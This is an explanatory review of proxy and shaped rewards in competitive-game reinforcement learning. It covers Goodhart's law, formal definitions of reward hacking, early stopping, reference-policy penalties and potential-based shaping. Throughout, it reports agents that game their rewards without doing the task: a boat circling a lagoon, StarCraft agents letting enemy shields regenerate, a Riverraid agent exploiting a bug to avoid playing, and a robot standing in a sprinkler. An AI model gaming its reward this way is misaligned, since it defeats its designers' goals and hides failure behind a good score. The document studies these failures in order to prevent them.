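The researchers ran each training setup four times, changing only the random seed. Training reliably increased the shaped reward, usually to similar levels across the four runs, but the agents' win-loss results could differ drastically.

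*Gym-μRTS* also compared agents that chose actions for their units one at a time with agents that chose actions for every cell of the map at once. The second method led to a much higher shaped return but about the same win-loss return, which means few if any extra wins. Its agents built more barracks and combat units and learned to harvest with three workers, which the researchers had not seen in any existing MicroRTS bot.

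A designer can limit the problem by making sure that the smaller rewards never add up to a win. *Growing Action Spaces* (2019) does this for StarCraft battles with the reward

$$r_t = \frac{E_{t-1} - E_t}{E_0} + 4\,\frac{K_t}{M} + 8\,W_t$$

where *M* is the enemy's initial number of units and the other symbols have the same meaning as before. Without healing, an agent can earn at most 1 point for damage and 4 for kills, while winning adds another 8. A losing agent therefore always gets less than 5 points, and a winning one gets 13. Draws and timeouts count as losses.

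Dividing by the size of the enemy army keeps these proportions the same in every battle. A team that kills 23 of 24 identical enemies and then dies earns about 4.8 points, or 37% of the maximum, compared with more than 80% under the SMAC reward with 40 health per enemy. The formula prevents a loss from earning more than a win over a whole battle, as long as the agent can't earn points twice for the same health or units. It doesn't ensure that agents learn to win, and heavy discounting could still make early damage more attractive than a distant victory.

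Such limits are harder to set in full strategy games, where players keep producing units and collecting resources, so the total of the smaller rewards depends on how long the match lasts. Goodman and colleagues warn that poorly balanced points in a wargame can lead to unexpected and implausible behaviour, and that points can discourage an agent from exploring strategies the designer did not anticipate. For instance, a reward for barracks helps an agent discover armies but makes it less likely to try winning with workers alone.

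### Do correlated rewards often work well enough?

In its account of CoastRunners, OpenAI notes that designers use imperfect measures that are easy to calculate because it is often difficult or impossible to specify exactly what they want an agent to do. "Often this works well," OpenAI writes, although it can sometimes lead to undesired or even dangerous actions.

In *Gym-μRTS*, the reward allows a loss to score higher than a win, yet the best agent won 91% of its matches against 13 bots, including the winner of the 2020 MicroRTS competition. It played 100 matches against each bot. Harvesting, building an army and attacking all help an agent win the game. Units also have only a few hit points, so an agent that attacks effectively soon runs out of targets and has fewer opportunities to collect points by prolonging a match.

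The researchers trained several agents on the shaped reward but used the win-loss return to select which ones to evaluate. This mattered because runs with similar-looking shaped returns differed greatly in how often they won. The 91% figure is for a selected agent, so it doesn't show what a designer should expect from a single run. It also comes from one map, with the agent always starting in the same corner.

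In CoastRunners, by contrast, the score was both the training reward and the measure of performance. The researchers had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing, where an average score 20% above human players would look excellent even though the boat was driving in circles.

The StarCraft II score is harder for designers to defend by pointing to its correlation with winning. The correlation is plausible when both players are trying to win, since a player with a larger economy can usually build a larger army. But designers can learn little from that correlation about an agent that gathers resources and never builds an army with them. A correlation in ordinary matches is therefore not enough to justify the reward, because training can produce players that behave in ways ordinary players do not.

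How much a proxy reward misleads an agent also depends on the game's rules. In a SMAC battle without healing, the damage reward can still encourage poor targeting, but an agent can't earn the maximum without winning. If enemy shields regenerate, it can, so even a well-tested reward may become unsafe when a designer adds a new kind of unit.

OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles. *AI Finds A Way* also calls human judgment a natural response, since a person can easily see that the designer did not want an agent to circle a lagoon or wait for enemy shields to recover. Competitive games also allow an easier check, because the software already records who won. Researchers can compare the proxy return with the win rate throughout training and watch some matches when the two begin to diverge.

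## Why can a proxy stop tracking winning as the agent improves?

As with the StarCraft II score, a correlation between unit health and winning in ordinary matches may not hold for the policies that training produces. An agent trained on health can find policies that maintain a large health margin but rarely win. A weak agent may never find them, so a proxy can work well early in training and fail once the agent gets good at maximizing it.

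### Four policies and Goodhart's law

Take an invented battle with a time limit, in which running out of time does not count as a win. The agent can learn any of four policies:

| Policy | Win rate | Average health margin at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Flee in disorder | 5% | -60 |
| Stand and fight | 40% | -5 |
| Withdraw wounded units | 60% | +10 |
| Harass and never finish | 10% | +40 |

An agent that harasses its enemies keeps its distance, shoots and retreats. It deals damage while losing little health, but time usually runs out before it has killed the last enemies.

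Across the first three policies, the correlation between health margin and win rate is 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Suppose players use these three policies equally often, except that they harass in one match out of 1,000. The correlation weighted by use is still 0.98. But an agent that maximizes the health margin will harass in every match and win 10% of them.

If all four policies count equally, the correlation falls to 0.29. So even a positive correlation across every available policy doesn't guarantee that the policy with the highest margin is good.

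This is an example of Goodhart's law. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the law's common short form, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and illustrates it with exams. Students who know more usually get better marks, but a student under enough pressure to get good marks may cheat, which raises the mark without adding any knowledge.

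In the battle, training might raise the health margin from -60 to -5, then to 10 and finally to 40, while the win rate rises from 5% to 40% to 60% and then drops to 10%. The boat that circled a lagoon and the StarCraft II agents that let enemy shields recover both learned something like the last policy, which has the highest health margin but rarely wins.

Not every imperfect proxy produces this rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its values are wrong, but it ranks every outcome correctly, so optimizing it does no harm. The head start in health described earlier is an error of this kind. (A constant added at every step would be different, because an agent could collect more of it by prolonging the match.)

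How badly a proxy fails depends on how large its errors can get. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how, under very strong optimization, optimizing further stops helping as extreme errors become more common relative to extreme values of the goal, and makes the result worse if they become more common still. A reward for damage dealt looks vulnerable to this when enemies can heal, because the highest damage totals may then come mostly from error.

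### When is a proxy hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed a formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average return of policy π under one reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its average return under another. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

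In the table, withdrawing has a lower health margin than harassing but a higher win rate, so the health and win-loss rewards are a hackable pair. A pair is unhackable if the two rewards never rank any two policies in opposite orders. A tie under either reward doesn't count as an opposite order.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. Whether it is safe to leave something out of a reward therefore depends on how much the missing parts are worth together.

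The main theorem concerns stochastic policies, which choose actions with certain probabilities, as AlphaStar's policy does. Under the theorem, two rewards can be unhackable over all such policies only if one of them gives every policy the same return, or if both rank all policies in the same order. (The paper's abstract includes only the first case.) To be unhackable, a useful proxy must therefore rank every policy exactly as the true reward does.

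The reason is easiest to see with an agent that makes a random choice before each match. Suppose harassing is impossible, so the health margin ranks the remaining three policies correctly. The agent withdraws its wounded in 70% of matches and flees in 30%. Its win rate is then

$$0.7 \times 60\% + 0.3 \times 5\% = 43.5\%$$

and its average margin is 0.7 × 10 - 0.3 × 60 = -11. Standing and fighting wins less often, at 40%, but has a better margin of -5. So the health margin gives the wrong order even without the harassing policy.

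An agent that makes one random choice per match has to remember it. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that depend only on the current situation. The average return is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} F^{\pi}(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the visit count, or how often the policy takes action *a* in situation *s*, with later visits discounted. If each policy is a point in the space of visit counts, policies with equal returns lie on a flat surface. Two rewards that order policies differently have surfaces at different angles, and somewhere between those surfaces are policies that one reward ranks higher and the other lower. Stochastic policies fill a whole region of this space, so such policies always exist. Considering only policies close to the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, doesn't avoid the problem.

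The theorem doesn't apply to a finite set of policies. For such sets, Skalse and colleagues showed that an unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always do. If one of the two is truly better, a proxy can only rank them correctly, reverse them or treat them as equal, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, hackable or constant on that set. The corrected result is of limited help with health rewards because it guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists. The four policies in the table are a finite set, and the health margin is hackable on them.

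#### Bonuses for winning

A health reward can be hacked even if it includes a large bonus for winning. Under the *Growing Action Spaces* reward, a win earns 13 points and any loss earns less than 5, but a policy's average return also depends on how it loses. Suppose one policy tries an ambush that wins 40% of battles and does no damage in the rest, for an average of 5.2 points. Another wins only 10% but kills 23 of 24 enemies whenever it loses, earning about 4.8 points each time. The second policy averages 5.6 points, so it gets a higher return while winning less often.

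*Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) describes agents with an even larger bonus for winning. They received 100 points for a win, 1 for knocking out an opposing Pokémon, and up to 1 for restoring a Pokémon's full health. The designers intended winning to dominate, but the agents tended to use healing moves to survive in clearly lost positions. When the chance of winning is close to zero, a bigger bonus makes little difference to the choice between moves, while healing still earns points. The agents probably lose few extra games this way. It would be more serious if an agent healed half a health bar when attacking would raise its chance of winning by 0.4 percentage points. Healing would earn 0.5 points, while the better chance of winning would add only 0.4 on average.

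In the earlier example, a fighter wins six close rounds and loses four heavily. This contradicts the claim in *FightLadder* that its hit-point reward always agrees with win rate, at least for the damage terms. The winner's bonus could correct the ranking only if a narrow win earned nearly as much as a wide one, but the bonus increases with the winner's remaining health. Leenders and colleagues are more cautious, noting that the intermediate terms of their MicroRTS reward may not rank policies as win rate does.

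Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, because a single disagreement makes a proxy hackable, even if it is tiny or training would never lead to it. In the example with random choices, a designer who trusted the health margin would lose only 3.5 percentage points of win rate, whereas choosing to harass instead of withdrawing would lose 50. They suggest that a looser definition could ignore small disagreements or account for how likely an agent is to encounter each policy.

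### More capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how an agent's abilities affect its behavior under a flawed proxy. They designed nine proxies for four simulated tasks: traffic control, epidemic response, insulin dosing and the Atari shooting game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and measured the true reward separately. In their main experiments, they varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

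With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell. In four of these, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In one traffic task, the true goal was to shorten the average journey, but the proxy was the cars' average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car from a side road onto the highway. Larger ones stopped the car on the side road, which let the many cars on the highway drive faster but left the stopped car's passengers stuck.

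The results from agents with small networks did not indicate what would happen with larger ones. Suppose a small network can learn only the first three policies in the battle example. A designer who compares networks of increasing size will see both health and wins improve until a network is large enough to learn to harass.

The two Riverraid proxies were not among the five failures, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on one of them, the proxy and true rewards both rose at first, and then the true reward fell. The true reward was for staying alive and flying smoothly, and the proxy gave too little weight to smoothness.

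The other proxy rewarded the plane for surviving and penalized shooting, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks shot less but survived much longer, and they scored more points by passing checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without playing. Similarly, a reward for preserving health can help an agent that has to keep moving forward, but fail if the agent finds a way to avoid playing.

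Pan and colleagues also checked whether the failures happened because the proxy and true rewards were only weakly correlated. For each network size, they took one version of the agent from the first 1% of training and another from the point where the proxy reward was highest, and ran each 30 times. The correlation was usually lower in the later version but still high, and it was negative in only one environment. So a designer can see that a trained agent's better runs on the proxy are also better on the true reward, and miss that an earlier version earned more true reward overall.

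These results don't show how often health rewards fail, because Pan and colleagues chose the proxies to be flawed and none of the tasks was a contest between two players.

### Stopping before the win rate falls

If the true reward rises and then falls, a designer can try to stop training at the peak. Karwowski and colleagues studied how often this pattern occurs and whether a designer can find a safe stopping point without measuring the true reward. They used small artificial environments, mostly grids, trees and random networks of states. In each one, they drew two rewards at random, treated one as the true reward, and created proxies at ten distances from it. They optimized each proxy to increasing degrees.

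Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. This happened less often when the proxy was closer to the true reward or the agent was made short-sighted, although looking ahead helped the agent avoid a mistake in the battle between Marines described earlier. The 19.3% figure comes from random rewards in tiny environments, so it is not an estimate for real games.

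Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall geometrically. The visit counts that an agent can achieve form a solid shape with flat faces. At first, the agent can move in the direction that improves the proxy fastest, and if the proxy is reasonably close to the true reward, both improve. When the agent reaches a face, it can only continue along it, and this new direction may reduce the true reward. In a strategy game, learning to shoot at enemies and stop blocking allies would improve both health and win rate. After that, the agent may only be able to increase its health margin by avoiding fights it needs to finish.

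Their stopping rule requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The angle is 0 when both rank all policies identically. Training should stop at policy $\pi_i$ when

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert F^{\pi_{i+1}} - F^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\, \lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$$

The left side is the improvement in the proxy divided by the change in behaviour needed to get it. On the right, $\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$ is the size of the part of the proxy reward that can affect the order of policies. When the agent has to change its behaviour a lot for a small improvement in the proxy, the true reward could already be falling.

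Suppose the changes in behaviour between the four successive policies have sizes 1, 0.5 and 2. The margin rises by 55, 15 and 30, or by 55, 30 and 15 per unit of change. With a reward size of 60 and a limit of 20 degrees, the threshold is about 21, and training stops at withdrawing the wounded, which is the best policy. With a more cautious limit of 40 degrees, the threshold is about 39, so training stops at standing and fighting, and the agent wins 40% of its matches instead of 60%.

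In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also needs visit counts, which are hard to estimate in a large game, and its guarantee no longer holds if the real angle exceeds the limit. In a competitive game, a designer can instead test saved versions of the agent and keep the one that wins most often.

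#### What to measure during training

Choosing the version with the highest proxy reward would not give the same protection. *Faynt* (2026) describes agents for the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee. Their reward depends mainly on lives lost and damage taken, and 100 points of damage count as much as one lost life. Each player's reward is the difference between the two players' totals. The training games have no limit on lives or time, so nobody wins them. One saved agent comes from the training step with the highest reward per frame against a particular opponent. That measure is sensible in Melee because a player loses a real match by running out of lives. In the four-policy battle, the same method would select the agent that harasses.

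Win rate can also be misleading when it is measured against the wrong opponent. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) trained two agents against each other and tested one of them against an opponent that moved at random. The agent's win rate in these tests fell from 73.5% after 8,000 episodes to 21.6% after 12,000. The two agents' win rate against each other stayed near 50% throughout, because each had adapted to the other. The decline came from the choice of training opponent rather than from a proxy reward, but a designer who monitored only self-play would miss either problem.

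Stopping training early doesn't help if the true reward never rises. In an example from outside competitive games, *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) trained an agent for 500 episodes on a proxy reward that the agent could earn partly by covering things up instead of delivering them. Its true reward stayed near zero throughout, so no earlier version was worth keeping. A second agent, trained for 800 episodes with a constraint against covering, reached the same proxy reward of 23 and a true reward of 2, compared with 0 for the first agent.

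### Staying close to a reference policy

Another remedy is to penalize the agent for moving too far from play in which the proxy is known to work. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base a definition of reward hacking on this idea. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations reached by a reference policy, such as one that imitates human players, though the correlation may break down elsewhere. Hacking occurs when an agent optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

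This definition, unlike the one from Skalse and colleagues, doesn't require a proxy to rank every possible policy correctly. A health reward could meet it in many combat games, because players trying to win usually benefit from keeping their units alive. The reward would probably not meet it if the reference policy were an agent that had not yet learned to fight.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the change in true reward. In simplified notation, it is

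$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Both changes are relative to the reference policy and in standard deviations, and *r* is the correlation. The term χ² measures how much the new policy differs from the reference policy in how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there. If the new policy does something 1,000 times as often, χ² becomes very large. The limit doesn't apply if the new policy does things that the reference policy never does.

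We can apply this to the battle by treating each match as a single choice among the four policies. The reference policy harasses once in 1,000 matches and picks each of the other three equally often, so it wins 35% of the time and *r* is 0.98.

| New policy | Proxy improvement | χ² | Guaranteed change in win rate | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always withdraw the wounded | 0.94 | 2 | At least +15.6 points | +25 points |
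| Always harass | 1.93 | 999 | No useful limit | -25 points |

Harassing improves the proxy about twice as much as withdrawing wounded units does, but the formula offers no protection because the reference policy hardly ever harasses. An agent whose reward includes a suitable penalty for distance from the reference policy would therefore withdraw its wounded units instead.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested such penalties in several environments, including three tasks from Pan and colleagues and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes but can earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler from which all the plants look watered. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with each penalty at the strength that worked best. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

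| | Traffic | Epidemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | -2.28 | -12.26 | -72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy with no penalty | -57.38 | -29.57 | -599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy with penalty on action probabilities | -1.29 | -12.29 | -74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy with penalty on situations and actions reached | -1.15 | -11.17 | -47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | -0.93 | -2.65 | -43.4 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than the reference policy. The penalty on action probabilities failed to improve on the reference in two of the four tasks. Small changes in each action can add up. For example, if an agent gives slightly less insulin every time, the patient's glucose can drift far from normal. Similarly, an army that is slightly more likely to retreat at each decision could spend the whole match out of range.

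*Faynt* and AlphaStar nevertheless penalize the agent when its action probabilities move away from those of an earlier policy, which came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test competitive games, so it is unclear whether a penalty on the situations the agent reaches would work better there. That penalty is also harder to compute, because it requires a second network to estimate how unusual each situation is.

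*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the agent to do well under a set of rewards that are each sufficiently correlated with the true reward, rather than under a single proxy.

Staying close to a reference policy also makes it harder to discover good strategies that the reference policy never uses. In the epidemic task, the best result with any penalty was -10.24, while an agent trained on the true reward reached -2.65. A game-playing agent that stays close to human play could miss improvements in the same way.

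## When does an added reward leave the best strategy unchanged?

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding a potential-based shaping reward never changes which policy is best. Unlike a penalty for leaving a reference policy, this kind of reward doesn't discourage an agent from finding new strategies.

The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, which gives a number to every state of the game. When the game moves from state *s* to state *s′*, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

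$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor that the learning algorithm already uses. Φ can be the health difference, the score or the number of barracks. The guarantee holds even if Φ has nothing to do with winning, although such a potential would not help the agent learn.

### Why the added rewards cancel

Over a match that starts in state $s_0$ and ends after *T* steps in state $s_T$, the added rewards contribute

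$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The terms for the states in between cancel in pairs, as they did for the health-difference reward. Because *F* includes γ, $+\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$ and $-\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$ cancel exactly even when γ is below 1. If the designer sets Φ to 0 at the end of the match, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$.

The agent cannot influence the starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that if the starting state varies, every policy's average return falls by the average starting potential. The shaped reward therefore ranks all policies exactly as the win-loss reward does, which makes the two rewards an unhackable pair by Skalse and colleagues' definition.

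The potential can't replace the win-loss reward, because on its own it gives every policy the same return. Adding it to the win-loss reward changes when the agent receives reward, but the total depends only on the result and the starting state.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any added reward not derived from a potential changes the best policy in some game. Suppose an agent can reach the end of a match directly or by a detour. Under a potential, both routes earn the same total added reward. Suppose instead that the added reward is larger by Δ for the detour. In a game where the direct route is better by Δ/2 under the original reward, the detour becomes better by Δ/2 once the added reward is included, so the best policy changes.

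*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes explicit that the converse applies when the designer assumes nothing about the game's rules and rewards. A reward of another form may leave the best strategy unchanged in a particular game, but the designer has to show this for that game.

### Health as a potential

The health-difference reward described earlier already has this form at every step but the last, provided γ is 1. In the worked skirmish, let Φ be A's health minus B's, divided by 100:

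| | Potential afterwards | Added reward for A | Win-loss reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volley 1 | 0.2 | +0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Volley 2 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Volley 3 | 0 (match over) | -0.4 | +1 | 0.6 |

The rewards add up to 1, the value of the win. If A splits its first volley, it receives 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, which also add up to 1. A win with 40 health left is therefore worth no more than a win with 30. A designer who cares about casualties would have to include them in the main reward.

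When γ is below 1, an agent that holds a constant lead loses (1 - γ)Φ at every step. At γ = 0.99, a lead of 0.4 reduces the reward by 0.004 per step. This penalty corrects for discounting. If the designer rewarded the plain change in health instead, a lead gained early would count in full while the matching subtraction at the end counted for less, so the agent would gain by taking a lead early and holding it.

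The agent can no longer collect endless points by damaging enemies that heal. Suppose the armies start with equal health, Φ is the health difference in hit points, and γ is 0.99. The agent takes 10 points off an enemy and receives 9.9. When the enemy recovers, the agent receives -10, which counts as -9.9 after one step of discounting, so the two rewards cancel.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual summary, that a cycle earns nothing, as too strong. If the agent is 20 points behind, the same cycle earns 10.1 and then -9.8, which total about +0.4 after discounting. But the agent would get the same 0.4 for standing still for two steps, and the adjustment at the end of the match cancels it, so no policy can raise its total by looping.

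### The end of the match

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that, in matches of finite length, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ stays in the return if Φ is not set to zero at the end. That term depends on how the agent played. If Φ is the agent's health margin, the agent receives a reward for its final margin in addition to the reward for winning or losing.

Take the four policies from the battle with a time limit. Suppose the armies start level, a win is worth 1 and anything else 0, γ is 1, and Φ is the health margin divided by 50:

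| Policy | Average margin | Return if Φ ends at 0 | Return if Φ keeps its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flee in disorder | -60 | 0.05 | -1.15 |
| Stand and fight | -5 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Withdraw wounded units | +10 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Harass and never finish | +40 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Without the end condition, the best policy is to harass, which wins 10% of matches. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires the potential to be zero in every terminal state. Here that must include running out of time, because if the programmer resets Φ only when an army dies, the harassing agent still gains from the added reward.

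The end condition can also make the total reward at the moment of winning negative. If Φ were the raw health difference in the skirmish and a win were worth 1, A would receive -39 at the moment of victory. The guarantee still holds because A cannot avoid this penalty by delaying the win. At γ = 0.99, each step of waiting gives A a reward of -0.4, and the discounted total for waiting forever is -40. But a learner with poor value estimates could easily conclude that winning is bad, so a designer has good reason to keep the potential small compared with the reward for winning.

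### Several players

The proof applies directly when the opponent's policy is fixed, because the opponent is then part of the environment. When the opponent is also learning, the best policy depends on what the opponent does, so theorists look for a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of policies, one for each player, where no player can do better by changing only its own policy.

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) proved that potential-based shaping preserves Nash equilibria. Each player can have its own potential, as long as it is zero at the end of the game. If the other players' policies stay fixed, shaping shifts all of a player's returns by the same constant, so its best reply doesn't change. The paper also proved the converse. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*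 (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) reached the main result independently and showed that it holds regardless of how many agents receive shaping.

The players' potentials do not have to be equal and opposite. If the added rewards were based on potentials, two Dota 2 teams could not both gain from endlessly gathering gold, even if OpenAI had not subtracted the enemy team's rewards.

However, a game can have more than one equilibrium, and shaping can influence which one the agents learn. Suppose two allied units win 80% of battles if both attack, 50% if both hold their position, and 10% if only one attacks. Attacking together and holding together are both equilibria, because a unit that switches alone lowers the win rate to 10%. Shaping can't remove either, but it changes what the units try early in training, which may determine which equilibrium they learn. Devlin and Kudenko cite two earlier applications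 in which potential-based shaping made agents more likely to reach a better equilibrium.

This matters most for teams because, as Lu and colleagues note, every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives a given player the same average result. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that self-play reaches an equilibrium.

### What a learner gains from shaping

The theorem compares finished policies. It doesn't cover how quickly a learning algorithm finds a good one, or whether it ever does.

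*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) examines how shaping affects algorithms such as Q-learning, which keep an estimate of the future return for each action in each state. The paper compares two learners. One receives shaping rewards and starts with all its estimates at 0. The other receives no shaping rewards and starts with its estimates in each state *s* at Φ(*s*).

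Suppose the game moves from a state with potential 0.2 to one with potential 0.4, the ordinary reward is 0, and γ is 0.99. The shaped learner's value estimate is 0 for both states, so its error is just the added reward, 0.99 × 0.4 - 0.2 = 0.196. The other learner gets no added reward, but its value estimates for the two states are 0.2 and 0.4, so its error is also 0.99 × 0.4 - 0.2 = 0.196. Both learners therefore adjust their estimates by the same amount.

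Wiewiora proved that this continues for as long as the two learners have the same experiences. In any state *s*, their estimates differ by Φ(*s*) for every action. Most common rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the actions' estimates, so the learners behave identically. Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to several agents learning at once.

For a small game, then, a designer could write Φ into the table of starting estimates. This is harder with a neural network, which has no such table, so shaping is a practical substitute. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for exact equivalence unrealistically strict.

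A similar argument applies to the policy-gradient method described earlier. If Φ is 0 at the end of the match, the shaped return from step *t* is $G_t - \Phi(s_t)$. Subtracting a number that depends only on the state changes the noise in the updates but not their average, for the same reason that updates cancel when an agent always loses. Φ therefore works much like a learned value function, but it is available before the agent has learned anything.

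#### Good and bad potentials

The ideal potential is the value of each state under best play. Lu and colleagues show that with this potential, a player could choose the best action by comparing the actions' average immediate rewards, without working out how each one affects later rewards. Nobody has this function for a real game, since having it would mean the game was already solved, so designers look for an approximation.

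Total health is a crude potential. In the skirmish, it gave the same reward whether A concentrated its first volley or split it. The earlier index of fighting strength, which accounts for the number of units, does better. If Φ is the logarithm of the ratio of A's index to B's, and γ is 1, concentrating fire earns 0.59 in the first volley and splitting it earns 0.18. The designer can switch from one potential to the other without changing which strategy is best, a large practical advantage over adjusting the weights of an ordinary health reward.

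A poorly chosen potential can make learning slower than it would be without shaping. Wiewiora points out that an agent whose starting estimates are too low may need time exponential in the size of the problem to find the goal even once. With optimistic estimates in a game without chance, the time grows only polynomially.

In the earlier example, an army must lose 40 health to take a valuable hill. A health potential penalizes the agent for the loss immediately and offsets the penalty later. An inexperienced agent may give up on the attack before it learns the hill's value. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the damage from a terrible potential as limited, since the best policy stays the same. That is true, but training may end before the agent finds that policy.

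Potential-based shaping also does not solve the problem of heavy discounting, so a designer who uses it still needs a γ close to 1. An early health lead earns an immediate reward, but small penalties at every later step cancel it. The total returns of two opening moves therefore differ only in their heavily discounted chances of winning. The ordinary health rewards in Blade & Soul gave early hits lasting weight, but by changing the objective.

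Software can learn or adjust the potential Φ during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee still holds if the algorithm uses each state's potential as it was when the state was visited, because the terms still cancel in pairs. Wiewiora's equivalence, however, no longer holds when Φ changes.

### Why OpenAI Five's rewards fall outside the theorem

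OpenAI Five's designers borrowed the idea of rewarding changes in the state, but they rewarded a hero for gaining gold without penalizing it for losing gold. Each unit gained earned 0.006 points, so a hero that gained 100 gold, lost it and gained another 100 received 1.2 points. A potential based on the hero's current gold would have given it a net 0.6 points, then subtracted them at the end of the game.

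A designer could instead use the total gold a hero has ever earned as the potential, since that total never falls. But the designer would then have to subtract the whole amount from the hero's reward when the match ended. OpenAI Five's heroes kept their reward for gold, and a team that destroyed a barracks but lost the match also kept its reward for the barracks.

Because the rewards were scaled by game time, losses and gains did not cancel, even for health. A hero that fell to half health at 10 minutes lost 0.34 points but regained only 0.20 if it recovered at 20 minutes. Under Devlin and Kudenko's later result, OpenAI could have kept the best strategy unchanged by shrinking the potential itself over time, with a matching deduction at each step, but it shrank the rewards for changes instead.

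The rewards may not have harmed OpenAI Five, because the converse theorem guarantees only that such rewards would change the best strategy in some game, which need not be Dota 2. Sharing rewards within the team and subtracting the enemy's average would have been compatible with the theorem, because a weighted sum of potentials is itself a potential.

### Two tests in Generals.io

Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, used a potential in a full competitive game. In Generals.io, territory and captured castles produce new units, so material leads tend to grow. Their potential combined three comparisons with the opponent:

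$$\Phi = 0.3\,\phi_{\text{land}} + 0.3\,\phi_{\text{army}} + 0.4\,\phi_{\text{castle}}$$

Each φ is the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's total to the opponent's, scaled to lie between -1 and 1. Because of the logarithm, having twice the opponent's total and having half of it give values of equal size and opposite sign.

Straka and Schmid first trained a network to imitate human moves from 16,320 games, chosen from 347,000 replays. They then improved it through self-play, which took 36 hours on one graphics processor for the best agent. That agent reached the top 25 on the public one-against-one ladder and won 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe, previously the strongest bot.

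In a comparison of agents from successive stages of development, with 2,000 games per pair, the agent trained with reward shaping won 71.9% of its games against one trained by self-play without it. The unshaped agent spent most of its time massing an army and attacking, which experienced players could fend off. The shaped agent built up a material advantage and took fewer risks.

If both agents had found the best policy, they would be equally strong, so the result shows that shaping helped agents that were still far from optimal. The added reward may also have changed the goal slightly. Straka and Schmid's definition of the potential gives no special value for the end of a match, and without one, an agent gains from finishing with more material.

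The 2026 experiment by Straka and colleagues, the comparison of four shaped and four win-loss runs mentioned earlier, removed that doubt. It set the potential to zero at the end, used a γ of 1 and dropped the castle term:

$$\Phi = 0.3\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\log(a/a')}{\log 1.6}\right) + 0.3\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\log(l/l')}{\log 1.3}\right)$$

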